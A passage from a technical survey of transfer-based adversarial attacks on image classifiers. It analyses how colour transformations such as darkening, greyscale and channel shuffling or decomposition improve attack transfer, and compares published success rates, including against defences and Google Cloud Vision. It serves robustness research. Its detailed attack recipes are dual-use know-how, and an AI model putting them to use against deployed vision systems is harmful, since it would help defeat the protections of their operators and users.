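| Contrast times $k$ around a fixed grey $m$ | $kp + (1-k)m$ | $k h_R,\; k h_G,\; k h_B$ |
| Channel weights $a_R, a_G, a_B$ | $a_R R,\; a_G G,\; a_B B$ | $a_R h_R,\; a_G h_G,\; a_B h_B$ |
| Hue turned by 120° | $B,\; R,\; G$ | $h_G,\; h_B,\; h_R$ |
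| Greyscale | luminance $Y$ in all three channels | $w$ times $(h_R + h_G + h_B)$ |

Other hue changes in HSV can't be written as a single matrix, but the rule still works if $M$ contains the local rates of change at each pixel. Where a colour change pushes a value past 255 and the program clips it, the rate is zero, so that value contributes nothing to the gradient.

Brightness and contrast changes with positive factors never flip a gradient's sign by themselves. If the gradient from a darkened copy points in a different direction, the network must have responded differently to the darker image. The factor $k$ also gives SIM's copies unequal weight. If the gradients $h$ had the same size at every copy, the original would contribute 52% of the total and the fifth copy 3%, so it might matter little that the fifth copy falls outside the tested range. But if scaling did not change the loss at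 all, $h$ would be 16 times larger at the fifth copy than at the original, and all five copies would contribute equally.

### One pixel, worked through

Suppose that an attack averages over just two images, the current adversarial image and its greyscale copy. The gradients in this example are invented.

| Gradient for one pixel | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original colours | 0.600 | −0.500 | −0.200 |
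| At the greyscale copy ($h$) | 0.900 | 0.400 | −0.100 |
| Greyscale gradient mapped back | 0.359 | 0.704 | 0.137 |
| Mean of the original and mapped-back gradients | 0.479 | 0.102 | −0.032 |

The greyscale gradients add up to 1.2, and multiplying this sum by the luminance weights gives the third row. The blue entry is positive there, even though $h$ is negative for blue, because raising blue makes the grey lighter, which would raise the loss.

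Averaging changes the sign of the green gradient. On the first step, with the usual step size of 1.6, the original gradient alone would move the pixel (200, 100, 50) to (201.6, 98.4, 48.4), while the mean moves it to (201.6, 101.6, 48.4). The pixel's luminance then rises by 1.24 instead of falling by 0.64. This change is small, but an attack updates every pixel at every step.

In a plain average, copies with larger gradients contribute more. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the true class's score is $-(1 - q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to the true label. Its magnitude is 0.05 for a copy with $q = 0.95$ and 0.40, eight times as large, for one with $q = 0.60$. Backpropagation through earlier layers may change this ratio, but copies with lower $q$ tend to dominate the average.

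### Explanations for the better transfer

Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the copies act as an implicit ensemble. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, describe the limits of such an ensemble more precisely. Unlike separately trained models, its members $f(c_i(x))$ all have the same weights, so they can differ only in what the transformation changes and in how the surrogate's early layers encode that change. If two copies look different to a person but produce nearly the same early responses, their gradients are largely redundant.

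On this view, a greyscale copy should be useful to include in the average. Some filters in a network's first layer may compare colour channels, for instance by subtracting green from red, and these filters don't respond to a uniform grey. The network must then process the greyscale copy with its other filters, so a perturbation that works on both the colour and greyscale copies cannot depend entirely on the colour-comparing ones. This argument is based on how the filters work and is not tested here.

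Liu and colleagues varied the number of copies from 10 to 101 for several attacks. Success rates generally rose with more copies, by different amounts for different attacks. This would happen if the copies acted as an ensemble, but also if averaging them only reduced noise in the gradient. Their own attack also stretches images and changes their perspective, so its success can't be attributed to colour copies alone.

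Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability*, argue that an attack transfers better the more its copies differ from the original, as long as they keep their meaning. They measured the difference with LPIPS, a distance between the features that a separate network extracts from two images. In attacks from ResNet-18 on Inception-v3, TIM had a distance of 0.25 and a success rate of 57.4%, and SIM had 0.48 and 79.3%. Admix, which blends in a little of other pictures before darkening the copies, had 0.73 and 83.6%.

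The pattern fits, but the attacks also average different numbers of gradients, with SIM using 5 copies and Admix 15. Better evidence comes from the same paper's structure invariant attack (SIA), which divides the image into blocks and applies a randomly chosen transformation to each. Its average success rate on seven unseen models was 67.3% with the weakest single kind of transformation and 92.1% with all ten kinds. SIA uses 20 copies by default, so the number of copies is much less likely to explain this gap. Leaving out brightness scaling, the only colour transformation among the ten, lowered the rate to 90.1%, so the other nine could largely make up for it.

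However, visible variety among the copies is not always enough to improve an attack. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, some attacks that use other kinds of copies do no better than DEM, which averages gradients over several resized versions of an image. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' point that the differences that matter are inside the network. The ensemble and diversity explanations are therefore nearly the same, since an ensemble of identical members would work no better than a single member.

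A third explanation concerns the shape of the surrogate's loss around the finished image. A broad, flat maximum should depend less than a narrow one on the exact position of the surrogate's decision boundaries. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, define two measures of flatness over the neighbours $x'$ within a radius ξ (xi) of the adversarial image:

$$\Psi_0 = \max_{x'} \big(J(x^{adv}) - J(x')\big), \qquad \Psi_1 = \xi \cdot \max_{x'} \|\nabla J(x')\|_2$$

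Zeroth-order flatness is the largest drop in loss within a neighbourhood, and first-order flatness is the neighbourhood's radius times the largest gradient within it. On both measures, lower values mean a flatter region. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attack that optimises only for small gradients can settle on a flat patch surrounded by steep slopes, which they call deceptive flatness.

Flatter loss is associated with better transfer. The 2024 paper *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* reports rank correlations of −0.92 for a ResNet-50 surrogate and −1 for Inception-v3 between the variation of the surrogate's loss around adversarial images and their transferability. A value of −1 means that the two rankings were exactly opposite, so the least variable loss went with the best transfer. Results from attacks that search for flat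 regions also support this link. From Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 80.6% for RAP, which seeks zeroth-order flatness, 90.5% for PGN, which seeks first-order flatness, and 95.2% for their own attack, which combines the two. Their attack computes 80 gradients per step, though, so flatness may not fully explain its higher success rate.

The theory is more guarded. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) presents a flatness-seeking attack and concedes that a theoretical link to transfer is still missing. Zhang and colleagues have since derived a bound of this form, where $J_s$ is the surrogate's loss, $J_t$ the target's, Ψ (psi) a weighted combination of the two flatness measures, and $D$ a limit on how far the two models' losses differ nearby:

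$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[-J_t(x')\big] \;\le\; -J_s(x^{adv}) + \Psi + D$$

A smaller right-hand side guarantees a higher average loss on the target. A flatter region reduces Ψ, but the guarantee is weak if $D$ is large, and an attacker who has never seen the target cannot compute $D$. The bound in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) also depends on controlling the discrepancy between models. Flatness is not good in itself, either. *LGV* (2022) notes that a surrogate whose gradients had vanished entirely would have a perfectly flat loss, but the attacker would have no gradient to follow.

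Averaging gradients over colour copies is only indirectly linked to flatness. It favours a perturbation that keeps the loss high when the image becomes darker or greyer, so the loss is flatter along those directions. But colour changes can be larger than the changes Zhang and colleagues' attack samples. Halving a pixel value of 200 moves it by 100, while their attack samples neighbours within 48. A loss that stays high under darkening could still fall steeply under a small arbitrary change, so evidence about small neighbourhoods does not necessarily apply to colour copies.

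The last explanation is specific to colour. If classifiers rely more on patterns of light and dark than on hue, perturbing luminance should disrupt patterns that many models use. Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*, attacked 5,000 ImageNet images and measured the perturbation separately in luminance (Y) and chroma (Cb and Cr). For the iterative attack PGD on ResNet-50, at their largest budget, the average sizes were 9.09 in Y, 5.98 in Cb and 6.10 in Cr. The perturbation was largest in luminance in all 5,000 images, although it was divided almost equally among red, green and blue.

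The excess in Y arises because the attack tends to move a pixel's three colour channels in the same direction. Greyscale copies strengthen that tendency, since their mapped-back gradient always has the same sign in all three channels. The luminance formula alone would not produce the excess. If an attack moved each channel up or down at random, the typical changes in Y, Cb and Cr would be nearly equal, at 0.67, 0.62 and 0.66 of the step.

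It is unclear whether a greater share of luminance improves transfer. Pestana and colleagues restricted PGD to luminance and raised its success rate on ResNet-50 from 63.0% to 78.6% at a very small budget, but they made the perturbation on the same model they attacked, so the result doesn't measure transfer. Some evidence from other tasks is unfavourable. In *Perception Matters*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2020) attacked detectors of computer-generated faces and got better average transfer with a larger budget for chroma than for luminance. The luminance explanation also covers, at most, copies with reduced saturation. It cannot account for SIM through the gradient mapping, because darkening multiplies all three channels' gradients by the same number.

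The evidence best supports a modest version of the ensemble explanation, in which copies help when the same surrogate gives different but still relevant gradients for them. Flatness may describe the loss surface around the resulting image. The shift towards luminance follows from the mathematics of greyscale copies, but the idea that it improves transfer is still a conjecture.

### How strong the colour change should be

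A very weak colour change barely changes the gradient. For instance, multiplying brightness by 0.99 gives a copy whose gradient usually has nearly the same signs as the original's. Averaging gradients over twenty such copies takes twenty times as much computation as using one image, and the perturbation still depends on the surrogate about as much as before.

Very strong colour changes cause a different problem. De and Pedersen's results suggest that the surrogate no longer recognises the object in most copies that keep only the blue channel. The gradient then gives a direction that makes a wrong answer more wrong, which may not help against a target that receives the image in full colour. These copies also start with the largest gradient signals, because the surrogate gives the true label a low probability. Their gradients, once mapped back to the original image, are zero for red and green,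 so the average for blue can be dominated by the copies that the surrogate classifies worst.

Experiments with SIA show this trade-off, though with mixed transformations. Wang, Zhang and Zhang varied the number of blocks along each side of the image from one to five. Transfer improved up to three blocks and then fell slightly. They attribute the drop to greater variation among the gradients, which more copies can offset. The attack had its lowest success rates on every model with one copy per step, and it improved until about 20 copies, after which more copies only added computation.

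Averaging can remove only some of the error, however. If the copies' gradients scatter independently around a useful direction, averaging $N$ of them divides the variance by $N$. If every copy distorts the image so much that the gradients share a misleading component, that component remains however many copies are averaged. The attacker therefore has to set the strength of the colour change separately from the number of copies. One way is to check where a network's average loss begins to change. In Lin and colleagues' loss curves, the loss stayed nearly level when images were darkened to a tenth of their original brightness, but not when they were brightened by more than about 30%.

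## Colour-transformation attacks step by step

The published colour attacks differ in how strongly they change the colours, how many copies they use and how they weight the gradients. All of them build on MI-FGSM, so one algorithm covers the family:

1. Start from the original image, $x_0 = x$, with an empty running total, $g_0 = 0$.
2. Choose the colour transformations for this iteration and apply them to the current adversarial image $x_t$.
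3. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss for each copy.
4. Combine these gradients into a single gradient.
5. Divide it by the sum of its absolute values and add it to μ times the running total.
6. Move every colour value by α in the direction of the total's sign, staying within the budget.
7. Repeat lines 2 to 6 until $T$ iterations are complete.

The attacks differ mainly in lines 2 to 4. Momentum enters at line 5, when the copies have already contributed to one gradient.

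Most of the experiments use 1,000 ImageNet images, the usual MI-FGSM settings and the same seven convolutional networks, whose designs date from around 2016. Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101 are normally trained and serve as both surrogates and targets. The other three are Inception models with ensemble adversarial training and usually serve only as targets. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use these seven networks, so their results may not carry over to vision transformers or newer classifiers. The averages below are simple means over the unseen models in each paper's results.

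### Random brightness

Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Random Transformation of Image Brightness for Adversarial Attack*, use a single copy per iteration. With probability $p$, line 2 darkens the image by a random factor $r$:

$$c(x_t) = \begin{cases} r\,x_t & \text{with probability } p \\ x_t & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad r \in (1/16,\, 1]$$

The default is $p = 0.5$, so about five of the ten iterations use a darkened image. Like MI-FGSM, the attack needs one gradient per iteration, so line 4 has nothing to combine.

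Momentum does the averaging over brightness levels instead. With μ = 1, the final running total is the sum of ten gradients computed at different brightness levels. SIM adds its copies' gradients before normalising, which favours the larger ones. Here line 5 normalises each gradient separately, so a very dark image counts as much as a bright one. The order still matters, because the first gradient is part of all ten running totals and the last is part of only one.

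The printed algorithm uses the same name for the darkened copy and the adversarial image, so a literal implementation would continue from the darkened image. The objective darkens the image only inside the loss, which is clearly the intention.

The table gives average success rates in per cent. The first number in each cell is for the three unseen normally trained models, and the second is for the three adversarially trained ones.

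| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | DIM | Random brightness | Random brightness with DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 45.0 / 12.2 | 64.4 / 18.1 | 67.5 / 24.6 | 72.6 / 31.1 |
| Inception-v4 | 55.1 / 15.3 | 71.7 / 21.6 | 74.0 / 35.0 | 79.4 / 45.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 60.9 / 19.9 | 75.6 / 30.5 | 75.8 / 41.0 | 73.7 / 45.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 48.7 / 17.6 | 66.2 / 26.7 | 62.7 / 28.0 | 66.4 / 34.1 |

Random darkening improves on MI-FGSM with every surrogate, by 14 to 22 points on normally trained targets. Its advantage over DIM is much less certain. On normally trained targets, it beats DIM by 2 to 3 points when the surrogate is Inception-v3 or Inception-v4, ties with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, and loses with ResNet-101. On adversarially trained targets, it beats DIM with all four surrogates, but only narrowly with ResNet-101.

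Adding random darkening to DIM gives similar results. It raises the success rate on adversarially trained targets by 7 to 24 points. On normally trained targets, it raises the rate for two of the surrogates, makes no difference for ResNet-101 and lowers the rate by about 2 points for Inception-ResNet-v2. The attack also fools Inception-ResNet-v2 itself less often, 89.6% of the time instead of 98.0%. The combined version darkens the image at every iteration ($p = 1$), and ten iterations may be too few to find a strong perturbation under so much variation.

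Yang and colleagues also used six of the seven networks at once to make adversarial images, then tested them on the seventh. Random brightness with DIM fooled the adversarially trained models 72.1% of the time on average, against 47.8% for DIM alone. The gain is 24.3 points, as the journal version of the paper reports; the earlier version gives 23.5. This setup is unusually favourable to the attacker, because whenever the target was adversarially trained, so were two of the six surrogates.

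The ablations, which also used six surrogates, varied the probability $p$ and the range of $r$. Without DIM, the success rate on unseen models rose as $p$ went from 0 to 1, while the rate on the surrogates fell. The default of 0.5 is therefore a compromise between the two rates. Widening the range of $r$ from no darkening to the full (1/16, 1] also improved transfer.

A further test fixed $r$ at one value. Darker settings greatly increased success against adversarially trained models, even in the version with DIM, which by default darkens every image. Because a fixed $r$ doesn't vary the brightness, some of the benefit seems to come from attacking a darker image rather than from averaging over several brightness levels. For normally trained targets, however, Yang and colleagues report that a random factor worked better than a fixed one.

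### Random colour and HSV changes

*Adversarial Examples Generation Method Based on Image Color Random Transformation* (Bai, Wang and Guo, 2023) extends the idea from brightness to colour in general. At line 2, the attack randomly changes the image's colours within a limited range. According to the abstract, this improves transfer in ImageNet experiments with normally and adversarially trained networks. The abstract doesn't give the range or any success rates.

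*Image adversarial example generation method based on multi-space probability enhancement* (Wang, Fan and Liu, 2025) describes a similar attack that uses two random branches at line 2. One crops and pads the image, and the other changes its colours in HSV. A probability model controls which version goes to the surrogate.

Wang, Fan and Liu also tested each branch by itself, so the effect of colour can be seen separately. They attacked four surrogates together (ResNet-101, Xception, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4) and measured success on three unseen models.

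| Attack | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 86.5 | 78.4 | 53.9 |
| With HSV changes | 93.1 | 87.8 | 49.7 |
| With cropping and padding | 92.1 | 90.5 | 55.9 |
| With both | 94.8 | 92.9 | 56.5 |

Colour changes alone raise attack success on both normally trained targets but lower it by about 4 points on the adversarially trained one. Random darkening, by contrast, had its clearest advantage over DIM on adversarially trained models. Changes of hue and brightness may affect transfer to adversarially trained models differently, but the evidence is weak because the colour changes were tested on only one such model.

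The gain also depends on the surrogate. When Wang, Fan and Liu used ResNet-101 as the only surrogate, the full method raised average success on the five other normally trained networks from 69.9% to 78.7%. With Inception-v3, average success rose only from 66.4% to 69.4%. Their MI-FGSM baseline is much stronger than Yang and colleagues' (72.1% versus 48.1% when transferring from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4), so the two papers' success rates are not directly comparable.

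None of these attacks is called "colour-invariant". CIM usually stands for the crop-invariant method, a geometric attack, rather than a colour-invariant method.

### Separated colour channels

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2023) use much stronger colour changes in *Enhancing the Adversarial Transferability with Channel Decomposition*. (A different group, Lin, Song and colleagues, developed SIM.) Their channel decomposition attack method, CDAM, makes three copies of the image, each keeping one of the red, green and blue channels and setting the other two to zero. It then scales the brightness of the full-colour image and the three copies by each of the five SIM factors, from 1 to 1/16, which gives 20 images.

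CDAM also makes two noisy copies at each iteration, one by adding random noise to the image and one by subtracting it:

$$x_{add},\, x_{sub} = x_t \pm 0.2 \cdot \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ stands for random numbers from the standard normal distribution. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 51 on the 0 to 255 scale, three times the usual budget. The attack also applies the five darkening factors to the noisy copies, for a total of 30 gradients per iteration.

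At line 4, the attack combines the two groups:

$$\hat{g} = 0.2\,g_{colour} + 0.5\,g_{noise}$$

Each term is the sum of its group's gradients divided by five, the number of darkening factors. If all 30 gradients were identical, the noisy copies would contribute 56% of the result, the single-channel copies 33% and the full-colour copies 11%.

The printed formula differentiates the loss with respect to each copy. A program that follows it literally would produce gradients even for a copy's two empty channels, while one that maps the gradients back to the original image would set those channels' gradients to zero, so the two programs would run different attacks.

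The single-channel copies severely test the idea that colour copies should preserve the loss. ResNet failed on most of De and Pedersen's blue-only images, and CDAM darkens such images further. In the darkest blue-only copy, the orange-brown pixel (200, 100, 50) becomes roughly (0, 0, 3).

The complete attack nonetheless transfers well. Lin, Gao and colleagues report that examples crafted on Inception-v3 had an average success rate of 87.8% on the three unseen normally trained models, 8.8 points above Admix. Both attacks fooled Inception-v3 itself every time. With DIM and TIM added to both attacks, CDAM led Admix by 13.2 to 20.0 points on the three adversarially trained models.

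With four normally trained surrogates, the combined version reached 96.6% on the adversarially trained models. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper is inconsistent about the best earlier result. The abstract gives 88.2%, the introduction gives 85.6%, and the 7.6-point gain reported in the results section implies 89.0%.

The ablations do not show whether separating the channels causes the gain. Success depended most on the strength of the noise and peaked at the chosen value of 0.2. The weight of the colour group mattered less, with success highest at 0.2 and falling gradually as the weight increased. This group also contains the full-colour copies, so changing its weight does not isolate the effect of the single-channel ones. A run with the noise but no single-channel copies would be a better test.

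### Shuffled channels

A later attack keeps all three channels but changes their order. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Through Adversarial Attack Enhancer*, Zeng, Huang and Chen (2025) propose the channel shuffled attack method (CSAM), which uses all six orders of red, green and blue. One is the original order, two rotate the hue by 120° or 240°, and three mirror it on the colour wheel.

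CSAM also departs from the common algorithm in a less obvious way. As printed, it shuffles the original photograph once, before the first iteration, and then adds the same perturbation δ to all six versions. The objective for this part of the attack is therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{6} J\big(c_i(x) + \delta,\, y\big)$$

In the general objective for colour copies, the transformation recolours the perturbation along with the image. Here it recolours the image but not the perturbation, so the attack can add the six gradients without first putting their channels back in the original order.

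Most of CSAM's computation goes into noise gradients. For the unshuffled image, it draws six sets of random noise, both adds and subtracts each one, and repeats this at five brightness levels. By its formulas, that makes 60 noise gradients and 6 shuffle gradients per iteration. The accompanying description instead applies noise to every shuffled image, which would require far more gradients. In the formulas, the total is the sum of the noise gradients divided by five, plus 0.1 times the sum of the shuffle gradients. If all the gradients had the same size and direction, the five reordered images would contribute about 4% of the total.

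CSAM images crafted on Inception-v3 had an average success rate of 92.0% on the unseen normally trained models and 70.2% on the adversarially trained ones. SIM reached 66.5% and 26.4%. Wang and He's variance tuning, combined with the same darkened copies, reached 82.5% and 47.6%.

Zeng and colleagues then added DIM and TIM to CSAM and used adversarial images made on Inception-v3 to attack seven defended models, including a denoising network, random resizing and padding, and a network that compresses and reconstructs the image. CSAM's average success rate was 79.4%, compared with 64.8% for variance tuning and 57.0% for Admix, both with the same additions. Its lowest rate was 71.9%, against randomised smoothing, which classifies noisy versions of the image, and its highest was 88.4%, against the compression network.

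In the ablation, average success fell as the weight on the shuffle gradients increased, and it rose with the weight on the noise gradients and the number of noise sets. Zeng and colleagues also added the noise copies to FGSM, MI-FGSM, DIM and TIM without shuffling, and average success on the seven networks rose by 22.4 to 38.6 points. Noise alone can thus produce gains as large as those of the whole attack, so the attack's results should not be credited to colour.

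This result seems to conflict with the brightness experiments, in which Yang and colleagues also added Gaussian noise and found little effect on transfer. The results may differ because Zeng and colleagues averaged up to 20 noisy copies at each iteration, whereas the brightness attack uses only one image at a time. A difference in noise strength could also explain the disagreement.

### Switching, augmenting and resampling channels

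Shu, Tu and Liu (2026), in *Spatial-frequency collaborative adversarial example generation method based on class activation mapping*, tested two other channel-based attacks, channel switching and the channel augmentation attack CAAM, neither of which was their own method. They also tested SIM and the SSA attack, which alters the image's frequencies. The table gives average success rates, first on the unseen normally trained models and then on the adversarially trained ones.

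| Attack | From Inception-v3 | From ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| SIM | 66.9 / 32.8 | 61.5 / 23.4 |
| SSA | 83.6 / 49.2 | 87.3 / 48.3 |
| Channel switching | 85.3 / 49.0 | 76.4 / 46.3 |
| Channel augmentation (CAAM) | 86.8 / 62.3 | 88.0 / 68.0 |

CAAM has the highest rate in every column, although its lead over SSA on normally trained targets is under a point with ResNet-101 as the surrogate. Channel switching roughly matches SSA with Inception-v3 as the surrogate but falls 11 points behind it on normally trained targets with ResNet-101, so testing channel switching with only one surrogate would have been misleading.

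Shu and colleagues' own attack recolours only the object in the image. It separates the object from the background using class activation mapping, which measures how much each region affects the classification. It resamples the colour channels and randomly scales blocks within the object, and masks random frequencies in the background. It then averages the gradients over the transformed images.

The full attack, crafted on Inception-v3, reached 91.9% on the unseen normally trained models and 65.1% on the adversarially trained ones. Channel resampling and block scaling alone reached 79.7% and 40.2%, better than SIM but well below CAAM, so most of the full attack's lead depends on combining the two kinds of change. With DIM and TIM added, the full attack averaged 72.0% against five defences, including adversarial training and a diffusion model meant to remove the perturbation, compared with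 57.8% for SIM with the same additions. Shu and colleagues did not break the defence results down by component, so colour's share of that gain is unknown.

### The gains side by side

The next table lists each method's gain, in percentage points, on unseen normally trained models. The gains are calculated from unrounded averages. A dash means the paper's abstract and result tables do not give the number of copies.

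| Method | Transformation | Copies per iteration | Surrogate | Gain and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random brightness | Darkening by a random factor | 1 | Inception-v3 | 22.4 over MI-FGSM |
| Random brightness with DIM | Random darkening, resizing and padding | 1 | Inception-v3 | 8.2 over DIM |
| HSV changes | Random colour change in HSV | — | Four networks together | 8.0 over MI-FGSM |
| Channel decomposition (CDAM) | Single channels, darkening and noise | 30 | Inception-v3 | 8.8 over Admix |
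| Channel shuffling (CSAM) | Channel orders, darkening and noise | 66 | Inception-v3 | 25.5 over SIM |
| Channel resampling | Resampled channels and scaled blocks | — | Inception-v3 | 12.8 over SIM |

The last column can't be used as a ranking because the baselines differ too much. CDAM gains 8.8 points over a strong rival, while random brightness gains 22.4 points over plain MI-FGSM, which leaves far more room for improvement. CDAM and CSAM also add noise to the colour changes, so their gains are at best upper limits on what colour contributes.

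Random brightness gives the clearest evidence that a colour change itself can help, because it adds nothing else and needs no extra gradients. Its 67.5% from Inception-v3 is about the same as the 66.5% that Zeng and colleagues measured for SIM and the 66.9% that Shu and colleagues measured, although SIM computes five gradients per iteration. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different papers, and results for the same attack can vary between papers. For example, Shu and colleagues' figure for DIM is nearly 4 points higher than Yang and colleagues'. Even so, the comparison suggests that changing the brightness between iterations, instead of averaging several copies within each one, may give much of SIM's benefit on normally trained targets with a fifth of the computation.

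## Which colour changes help, alone and combined with geometric ones

Most papers on colour attacks test only one or two colour changes. Two larger studies compared colour changes with many other operations, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Ultimate Combo*, found that simple colour changes such as greyscale greatly help an attack that already uses the standard operations. Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2021), in *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack*, found geometric operations more useful than colour ones. (A different group, also led by a Yuan, developed Natural Color Fool.)

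### Adding one operation to a standard attack

Yun and colleagues collected 46 augmentations used to train classifiers. They tested ten of them one at a time, and none was competitive with existing attacks. They then added each of the ten to DST, an attack that combines DIM's resizing and padding, SIM's darkened copies and TIM's gradient smoothing.

The table gives average success rates in per cent for images made on Inception-v3 and tested on 11 other ImageNet models. DST alone reached 81.8%.

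| Added to DST | What it does | Success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Removes all colour | 87.0 | +5.2 |
| Colour jitter | Randomly changes hue, contrast, saturation and brightness | 85.9 | +4.1 |
| Random erasing | Fills a rectangle with random values | 84.9 | +3.1 |
| Channel swap | Exchanges blue and green | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| CutOut | Blanks out a rectangle | 84.1 | +2.3 |
| Fancy PCA | Shifts colours along their main directions of variation | 83.5 | +1.7 |
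| AutoAugment | Applies a learned mix of operations | 82.9 | +1.1 |
| Sharpening | Strengthens edges | 80.1 | −1.7 |
| Style transfer | Repaints the image in the style of a Picasso | 73.5 | −8.3 |
| CutMix | Pastes in part of another picture | 54.0 | −27.8 |

All four colour changes improved transfer, greyscale the most. Greyscale added 6.9 points at a budget of 8 and 5.1 points at a budget of 24. The channel weights in the greyscale formula hardly mattered as long as each was above 0.1. This makes sense because any positive weights give a mapped-back gradient with the same sign in red, green and blue.

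Adding greyscale raises the number of copies per iteration from 5 to 10, so some of its gain could come from the extra gradients. They probably do not explain all of the gain, since Yun and colleagues report that more copies barely improved the existing attacks.

None of the ten additions is purely geometric, and every attack in the table already includes DIM and TIM. The results therefore show that colour changes improve an attack that already uses geometric ones, but not whether they help more than another geometric change, such as a rotation, would.

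### Parallel copies and the search for combinations

An attack can combine several operations in series or in parallel. In series, each operation transforms the output of the previous one, so an image might be rotated, then blurred, then turned grey. In parallel, each operation transforms the current adversarial image separately, and the attack averages the gradients of all the results. Three operations that each produce five versions give 125 copies in series and 15 in parallel.

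Parallel composition worked far better than serial composition for a large set of operations. Attacks crafted on Inception-v3 had an average success rate of 88.9% with the operations in parallel and 26.1% with the same operations in series. Yun and colleagues suggest that long sequences damage the image too much. Inception-v3 correctly classified 82.4% of the copies of clean images made in parallel, but only 21.0% of those made in series.

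The search for the best combination began with all 128 subsets of seven methods: greyscale, CutOut, sharpening, style transfer, AutoAugment, Admix and DST. Adding one method to a combination nearly always improved the attack's transfer or left it unchanged, although style transfer and sharpening sometimes reduced it. The best combination, UltComb-Base, contained every method except style transfer.

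The same approach would be impossible with all 46 augmentations plus DST and Admix, which have about 280 trillion subsets. Yun and colleagues instead used a genetic search:

1. Start with 20 random combinations, giving each method a 55% chance of inclusion.
2. Measure how well each combination transfers.
3. Select combinations at random, favouring those that transfer better.
4. With 60% probability, cross a selected combination with another. The result keeps every choice on which the two agree and settles the others at random.
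5. Add or remove each method with 10% probability.

On the seven-method problem, the search reached over 99% of the best combination's success rate within two generations. On the full problem, it produced UltComb-Gen, a combination of 33 methods. These include colour jitter, colour inversion and fancy PCA, along with rotations, crops, perspective changes and several kinds of blur.

Greyscale's absence from UltComb-Gen is only weak evidence that it doesn't help. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so the choice of methods depended heavily on chance. UltComb-Gen includes CutMix, for example, even though CutMix lowered DST's success rate by almost 28 points.

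The next table compares the main attacks on ImageNet. Success rates are percentages averaged over several surrogates, and times are seconds per image on one graphics card with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. VMI-DST adds Wang and He's variance tuning to DST. UNDP-DT combines random noise and dropped patches with DIM and TIM, and runs for 100 iterations instead of 10.

| Attack | Normally trained targets | Adversarially trained targets | Copies per iteration | Time |
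|---|---|---|---|---|
| DST | 82.1 | 77.4 | 5 | 0.72 |
| UNDP-DT | 85.0 | 65.4 | 1 | 1.65 |
| VMI-DST | 82.9 | 82.5 | 105 | 11.29 |
| Greyscale with DST | 86.2 | 83.1 | 10 | 1.10 |
| UltComb-Base | 89.6 | 85.3 | 30 | 3.62 |
| UltComb-Gen | 92.6 | 91.8 | 165 | 40.27 |

Greyscale with DST does better than VMI-DST on both kinds of target and takes about a tenth of the time. UltComb-Gen is the most successful attack but takes 56 times as long as DST. Yun and colleagues found that using only 30 of its 165 copies cut the time to 5.54 seconds while succeeding about as often.

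More operations do not always help, though. In attacks from Inception-v3 with a budget of 24, greyscale with DST averaged 95.1% success, while UltComb-Base averaged 94.9% with three times as many copies.

The UltComb results may also slightly overstate how well the combinations transfer, because both searches ranked combinations by their transfer from Inception-v3 to the other ImageNet models, and many of those models were also targets in the final comparison. Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that played no part in the search, is a more independent test. Using four surrogates together, UltComb-Gen fooled it 82.1% of the time, barely more than UNDP-DT's 81.3%, while UltComb-Base fooled it only 76.5% of the time. UltComb-Gen did very well, however, against a defended group of CIFAR-10 models, reaching 46.5% at the smaller of two budgets, compared with 28.2% for greyscale with DST and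 26.6% for DST alone.

### Smoother gradients as an explanation

Yun and colleagues argue that augmentations help by making the surrogate's gradient change more smoothly from one point to the next. They prove this for random noise. Suppose an attack averages the gradient over Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\nabla_x J(x+\eta,\, y)\big]$$

If the loss changes at a rate of at most $L$, the averaged gradients at two points $x$ and $x'$ satisfy

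$$\|\hat{f}(x) - \hat{f}(x')\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{L}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\|x - x'\|_2$$

The printed theorem has σ² in place of σ, but the integral in its proof gives σ. In either form, more noise gives a smoother gradient. Adding noise averages the gradient over a neighbourhood of each point, and the neighbourhoods of nearby points largely overlap, so their averaged gradients are similar. Sharp features specific to the surrogate then affect the attack less.

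The proof does not cover greyscale, which is a fixed change and not random noise. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm the theorem's conditions for every augmentation, so they also measured how similar the gradients were from one iteration to the next. Attacks with more similar gradients tended to transfer better. However, Gaussian noise with DST had the most similar gradients but transferred slightly less well than UltComb-Base, so smoothness cannot be the only factor.

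### Choosing operations for each image

Yuan, Zhang and Shan's Adaptive Image Transformation Learner (AITL) selects a different set of operations for each image. To train it, they repeatedly draw four operations at random from a list of 20 and use them in an MI-FGSM attack on MobileNet-v2. They record the share of ten other models that the resulting image fools. A small network learns to predict this share from the image's features and a vector $h$ that encodes the four operations. Another part of the network learns to convert $h$ back into operations.

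When attacking a new image, the system again starts with four random operations. It changes their encoding in the direction that raises the predicted success rate $p$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma \, \nabla_h\, p$$

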